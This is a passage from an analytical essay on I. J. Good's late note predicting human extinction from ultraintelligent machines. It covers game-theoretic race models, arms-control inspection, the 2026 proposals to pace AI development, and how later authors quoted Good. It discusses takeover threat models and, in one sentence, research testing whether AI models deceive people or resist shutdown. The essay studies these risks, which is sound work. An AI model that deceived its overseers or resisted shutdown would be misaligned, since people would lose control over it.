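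If a catastrophe is valued at −100, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds one in six. That value is mild for human extinction, since it makes extinction only five times as bad as leading is good. At −1,000, a 2 per cent risk is enough to make building alone not worthwhile.

The outcome depends on how large the countries believe the danger is, and they may disagree. A country that believes the lower figures will build regardless of what its rival does, which can start a race. A rival that believes the higher figures then expects −25 if it builds and −28 if it doesn't, so it builds too, even though it would have preferred to avoid the race and thinks the first country has made a terrible mistake.

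The two halves of Good's argument are also in some tension. Countries race for a prize that the winner expects to keep. If their leaders were sure that the machine would take over, they would gain nothing by being first and would have no reason to compete. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asked why people who want America to stay ahead of China assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else. He also doubted that a small lead would bring military domination. In the first version of the game, if leading is worth 11 instead of 20, a country no longer gains by building alone. Good's argument is strongest if leaders overestimate the prize or underestimate the danger.

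### How rivalry makes builders careless

Competition may also lead people to build the machine less carefully, which would help explain how the competition Good cited could end in catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that somebody will build a very powerful AI and calculates how much safety the winner would give up. It cites Good's 1965 article among the arguments that such an AI would be powerful.

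In their model, *n* teams race to be first. Each has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

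The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this gain, the team adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

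*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, which rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls as *µ* rises, because a large *µ* means skill matters more than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also gave formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

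| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. When they know only their own, the weaker teams take the risks. A weak team is less likely to win against many opponents, so extra rivals can occasionally reduce the danger. In that case, with *µ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

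These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. The model supports Good in one respect, because rivals in it who would each prefer a safe machine might still build a dangerous one. But some races in the table end with full precautions, so competition does not guarantee a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested ways to reduce the danger, such as building trust, merging projects and agreeing to be more careful than each team would be on its own.

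### Whether rivals can check on each other

Rival countries had already agreed to limit some dangerous technologies by 1998, when Good wrote that people "cannot" prevent the takeover. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and all three kept to this for the rest of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

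Agreements without inspection have a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

The game shows why inspection helps. In the version with the smaller danger, both countries want to build. Suppose they promise each other not to. A country that cheats gets 8 if nobody notices. If the rival finds out early enough to catch up, it will build too, and the cheat gets −15. On average, cheating leaves a country worse off once the chance of early discovery is above 8 in 23, or about 35 per cent, so inspectors can deter it even if they miss many violations.

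An ultraintelligent machine would be harder to deal with than missiles, partly because a country might gain much more by cheating. One hidden machine might give its owner a decisive lead, whereas a few hidden missiles would not have won a nuclear war. If leading is worth 60 instead of 20, inspectors need to catch a cheating country about three times in four.

Software is also harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and watch them being cut up, but anyone with access to an AI model can copy it, and a computer centre may look much the same from outside whether it is running permitted programs or training a forbidden model. However, training the largest models takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using the experience of arms control to design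 checks that work even between countries that distrust each other.

Inspectors also need to know what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, a rival company, but pointed out that the measure does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make its models considerably more capable while staying within the limit.

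Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR unusually good access to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. Inspecting a government with something to hide would be much harder than inspecting a company that had invited METR in.

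Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* raises a similar worry, that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and inspectors under a treaty could similarly report whether a country had kept the rules without describing how its machines worked.

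### Restraint in late 2026

Good's argument now applies to real decisions, because companies and governments are discussing whether to slow AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is an early form of the process Good had predicted. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

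The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. If three competitors would all like to go more slowly, they may be in the second version of the game, in which they mainly need to trust one another. But Amodei also gave a reason for not simply stopping, which resembles Good's, that authoritarian powers may get the technology if careful developers don't build it. He said pacing did not mean halting progress, so the companies would still be building the machine even if every one of them agreed.

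The support for a slowdown may also be more self-interested than it looks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and objected to letting the industry police itself. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that keeps it ahead, whereas in the game both countries give up the chance to lead.

President Trump's first reaction was close to what Good would have expected. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he said the day after Amodei's essay that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks. By November he had become more flexible. In an interview reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails"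 but objected to rules that would leave America far behind China, which he said had none. This condition suggests that he would accept some restraint but doubts that China would. He would have no reason to attach it if he thought America should build AI regardless of what China did.

Trump's dealings with China moved in the same direction. Before meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later the White House announced a regular dialogue on the subject. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though the United States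 had tightened limits on advanced chip sales to China just before the meeting.

The clearest commitment from these talks is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment covers how AI is used, so a country could keep it while building an ultraintelligent machine as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

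The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for more on 30 November, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims, including that AI does what people want, that people can step in when it goes wrong, and that independent experts can check on developers. Good had wanted much the same kind of control but had not proposed inspectors. Burnham's plan is so far only an invitation, and its four aims do not include a limit on how capable a machine may be.

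Burnham had taken advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Warnings like this could make restraint more likely, because governments that think the danger is large have less reason to build alone. But the warnings need to reach every government in the race, since one that still believes the danger is small may build anyway.

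On the same day, Anthropic took a small step by itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that it promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one, and that it delayed the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks. A company that always built as fast as it could would do neither. Amodei, however, wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference may have several causes, but we would expect it if Anthropic were willing to wait two weeks while its rivals carried on, and two or three months if they had to wait too.

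## How later writers found and used the note

When Good died in April 2009, newspapers remembered him mainly as a codebreaker. Virginia Tech's obituary explains his work in statistics at some length and mentions *2001*, but leaves out the ultraintelligent machine. In the Guardian, Dan van der Vat (2009) named the 1965 article to explain why Kubrick had consulted Good, but did not describe its argument. More than three weeks after his death, the New York Times and the Washington Post had printed nothing, according to Language Log's *Good is dead*, although the Los Angeles Times (2009) had run a short notice. The Independent's remark about his occasional suspicions hinted at the later fear.

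The Telegraph's obituary, *Professor Jack Good*, linked Good more closely to HAL than the facts support. It said Clarke quoted Good's article in *2001* to explain how HAL "had acquired a mind of its own", but Clarke named Good only to explain how people could build HAL, not why it killed anyone. So a newspaper had connected Good's ideas with a machine that turns on people four years before the public heard of the note.

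The statistician David Cox (2013) wrote the entry on Good in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, which appeared online about nine months before Barrat's book. He mentioned Good's "speculations" on the future of computation but not the intelligence explosion. He also recorded a joke from the early 1950s, in which Good said that if he had gone back to pure mathematics he might have discovered something so important that bad people would do harm with it, whereas his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless. The joke is about people misusing a discovery rather than machines taking over.

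### Which parts of the 1965 article writers quoted

People who wrote about artificial intelligence took much more interest in Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on it, including the proviso about docility, but not the opening sentence about survival. He also described Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", proposed elsewhere, which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. During an intelligence explosion, a machine that expects a cleverer successor might have some reason to follow this rule, but its kindness to people would not oblige the successor to be kind to it. Vinge admitted that the rule's practical advantage was hard to state.

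The Singularity Institute, a research group in California, wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In its short paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) began by paraphrasing Good's idea, leaving out the proviso and the opening sentence. They then argued that very capable machines could cause human extinction without malice, by using up energy and other resources that people need to live. They credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but cited other people for the danger, apparently unaware that he had come to suspect the same outcome.

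"Humanity's Last Invention and Our Uncertain Future", a University of Cambridge article that the blog Afflictor reposted, used the opening sentence of Good's paper instead of the note. It presented Good as believing that the "survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. The writer also said the paper appeared in *New Scientist*, but it was published in *Advances in Computers*.

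Barrat complained that writers almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. He was largely right about the opening sentence but exaggerated how often they omit the proviso. Bostrom kept the proviso when he quoted the paragraph in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did Virginia Tech's archivists in a blog post from about the same time. Burden and colleagues also kept it in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), and commented that it "hints at the possible risks".

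| Where the writer introduces Good's argument | Proviso about docility | Opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Kept | Left out |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Left out | Left out |
| Barrat, 2013 | Kept | Kept |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Kept | Left out |
| Virginia Tech's archivists, about 2014 | Kept | Left out |
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | Kept | Left out |

Which passage a writer quotes affects how surprising the note seems. Someone who knows only the paragraph on the explosion, with its proviso, has read both a prediction and a caution, and would not be astonished to learn that Good later expected human extinction. Most of these writers did not quote the opening sentence, which is what makes him look like an enthusiast.

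### Barrat's case for a U-turn

Barrat had read the opening sentence and knew that Good had seen machines help to win a war, so he grouped Good with optimists such as Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicts that the great change will come in 2045 and is much more hopeful than Vinge that people will stay in control. When Barrat read the note in a car park in Blacksburg, he took it as a "late-in-the-game U-turn".

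Good's wording is the best evidence that he changed his mind. He contrasted what he had written "during the Cold War" with what he "now suspects". He also had little to gain from the correction. The intelligence explosion was one of his best-known ideas, and people who write a short account of their achievements for an award normally try to make their ideas look sound, but Good used some of the space to take back his famous sentence.

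The argument that Good changed his mind holds despite his earlier warnings. In 1965 he still recommended building the machine, and in 1970 he did not ask anyone to stop work on it. Going from thinking that we need the machine to thinking that it may cause our extinction is a reversal on the most important practical question, even if he knew about the danger all along.

Barrat made Good's change of view look sharper than it was. He wrote that Good had thought the explosion "inescapable and beneficial", but a few paragraphs later he wrote that Good was "acutely aware" that the machine could "blow up in our faces". He quoted the 1962 chapter on overpopulation and unemployment, but in the excerpt he did not mention the 1959 lecture or the 1970 article, in which Good wrote of extermination and extinction. He may not have known of them. Hardly anyone seems to have cited the 1970 article for its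 remarks on ultraintelligent machines before 2012, when Muehlhauser put extracts from both texts online.

### How the wording changed

The website io9 published Barrat's chapter on 2 October 2013, the day after the book came out, so anyone could read the passage without buying the book. Later writers who quote the note generally rely on Barrat's version.

Later writers made Good's fear sound more certain than his word "suspects" had. Immediately after quoting the note, Barrat wrote that he and Good "both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well". On a minor 2017 course page at Roanoke College in Virginia, only the second half of Good's sentence appears, without "suspects". The words "'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" are listed there as a quotation from Barrat, who is also wrongly credited with Vinge's criticism of Good.

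Barrat's account of the award could also mislead readers. He wrote that the IEEE had asked for the biography "as part of his acceptance speech", and only afterwards that nobody read it aloud. A reader who remembers only the first part may think Good warned an audience of computer pioneers in public, where colleagues could have questioned him and reporters could have taken notice. As far as anyone has shown, the audience heard nothing about extinction.

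Virginia Tech's archivists also quoted a 1998 speech in which Good said that Turing had mainly invented the statistical method used against Enigma. They did not name the occasion. It may have been the award ceremony, since the biography also covered Good's work with Turing, but Good often lectured on Bletchley Park.

Some writers have used HAL to make Good's fear look older than it was. In a 2021 magazine article, Virginia Tech mentioned his work on *2001* alongside the remark that he "had earlier written articles warning of" ultraintelligent machines. This is only partly true of the 1965 article, which contains warnings but urges people in its opening sentence to build the machine early. You On AI's *I. J. Good* says that he helped Kubrick imagine HAL, then turns to the note in the next sentence. Readers will naturally conclude that the film showed what Good already feared, but Kubrick may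 never have told him that the computer would kill anyone.

Many people who could have used the note did not. Virginia Tech's archivists quoted only the 1965 paragraph for Good's views on intelligent machines, although they look after his papers and had read Barrat's book. Burden and colleagues, in their section on early ideas, took the fear of machines making people redundant from Lukasiewicz and the possibility of extinction from Vinge, although Good had published both ideas by 1970. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) traced the idea of superintelligence to Good's 1965 article and to a warning by Turing. Turing had said in 1951 that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power, we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

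The story that opens *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) quotes the 1965 passage to explain a business plan. A secret team called the Omegas concentrates on making its AI good at programming AI systems, because the team accepts Good's argument that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. The plan does not depend on how Good felt about the result. In 2022 the British chip company Graphcore named a planned computer after Good, intending it as a step towards his ultraintelligent machine. Barrat used Good's phrase as the title of another book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in 2025.

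### Whether it was a reversal at all

Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument that Barrat was wrong to call the note a U-turn, though Muehlhauser's timeline has provided the material for one since 2012. Bostrom also pointed out, in an endnote to *Superintelligence*, that Good had expressed concern about the risks by 1970 and had called for an association to deal with them.

You On AI gives the other reading, calling the change of word "not a rejection of his idea, but its most honest completion". The claim is sounder than its wording, since "most honest" suggests without evidence that Good had been holding something back. From 1959 to 1970 he always made a good outcome depend on some safeguard, and in 1998 he gave a reason to think that nobody would put one in place. On this reading, Good had lost faith in people but had hardly changed his opinion of the machines.

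This reading fits the note's complaint about human behaviour well, and it explains why Good never withdrew his argument for an intelligence explosion. The reassurance in his 1982 paper is harder to reconcile with this reading, because he said nothing like it in the passage Barrat printed.

The two readings also depend on different parts of the 1965 article. Good's paragraph on the explosion includes a condition, and someone can accept the whole paragraph while expecting the condition to fail. Writers who start from that paragraph will see him as completing his thought. Those who start from the article's opening sentence, as Barrat did, will see him as taking it back, because that sentence has no such condition and Good no longer stood by it in 1998.

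### What Good's opinion adds to an argument

Writers who mention the note usually want to persuade readers that AI is dangerous, and the opinion of a well-informed person is some evidence for that. Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that ultraintelligent machines would cause human extinction, and that a pioneer like Good is 1.5 times as likely to come to suspect this if it is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14 per cent.

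The reader's estimate should rise by less if the reader has already considered Good's reason. An expert's opinion is valuable partly because the expert may know of arguments we have not heard. Once we have weighed the argument from competition, giving full weight to Good's being convinced by it would count it twice. If Good's opinion then warrants a factor of only 1.1, the reader ends up at about 11 per cent.

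How writers choose their experts also matters. If five of forty computing pioneers grow more afraid of machines in old age and five grow less afraid, an author who interviews only the first five can fill a chapter with pioneers who became more afraid, even though the group's overall level of fear has not changed. This objection applies less to Barrat than to most, because he went to Blacksburg to find out how Good had thought of the intelligence explosion and expected to be writing about an optimist. It applies more to people who found Good's name in a list of worried scientists.

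Good is more reliable on some subjects than on others. He was poor at predicting dates. Open Philanthropy (2016), a charitable funder, included his 1959 report in a review of old AI forecasts, and his later forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was wrong. He did better at predicting how AI would advance, since AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. His stated reason for pessimism was about how countries behave, which is outside a statistician's usual expertise. But Good had worked for years in intelligence and defence, and may have had more grounds for his opinion than he was free to give.

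Good mentioned no experiment or program in the printed passage, so his change of mind is not evidence about how intelligent machines behave. Researchers can now test whether AI models deceive people or resist being switched off, and a surprising result from one of those tests should count for much more than a sentence written before the models existed.

The argument from competition was not new either. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later somebody would build one. Cade also explained how competition would lead to a loss of control, which Good's note did not. A government that restricts what its machine may know will get worse advice than its rivals, but one that lifts the restrictions has in effect handed the country over to the machine. Vinge argued similarly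 in 1993 that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Cade and Vinge are better to quote than Good when trying to convince a sceptic that rivalry leads to a takeover, because they gave reasons for a conclusion that Good only stated.
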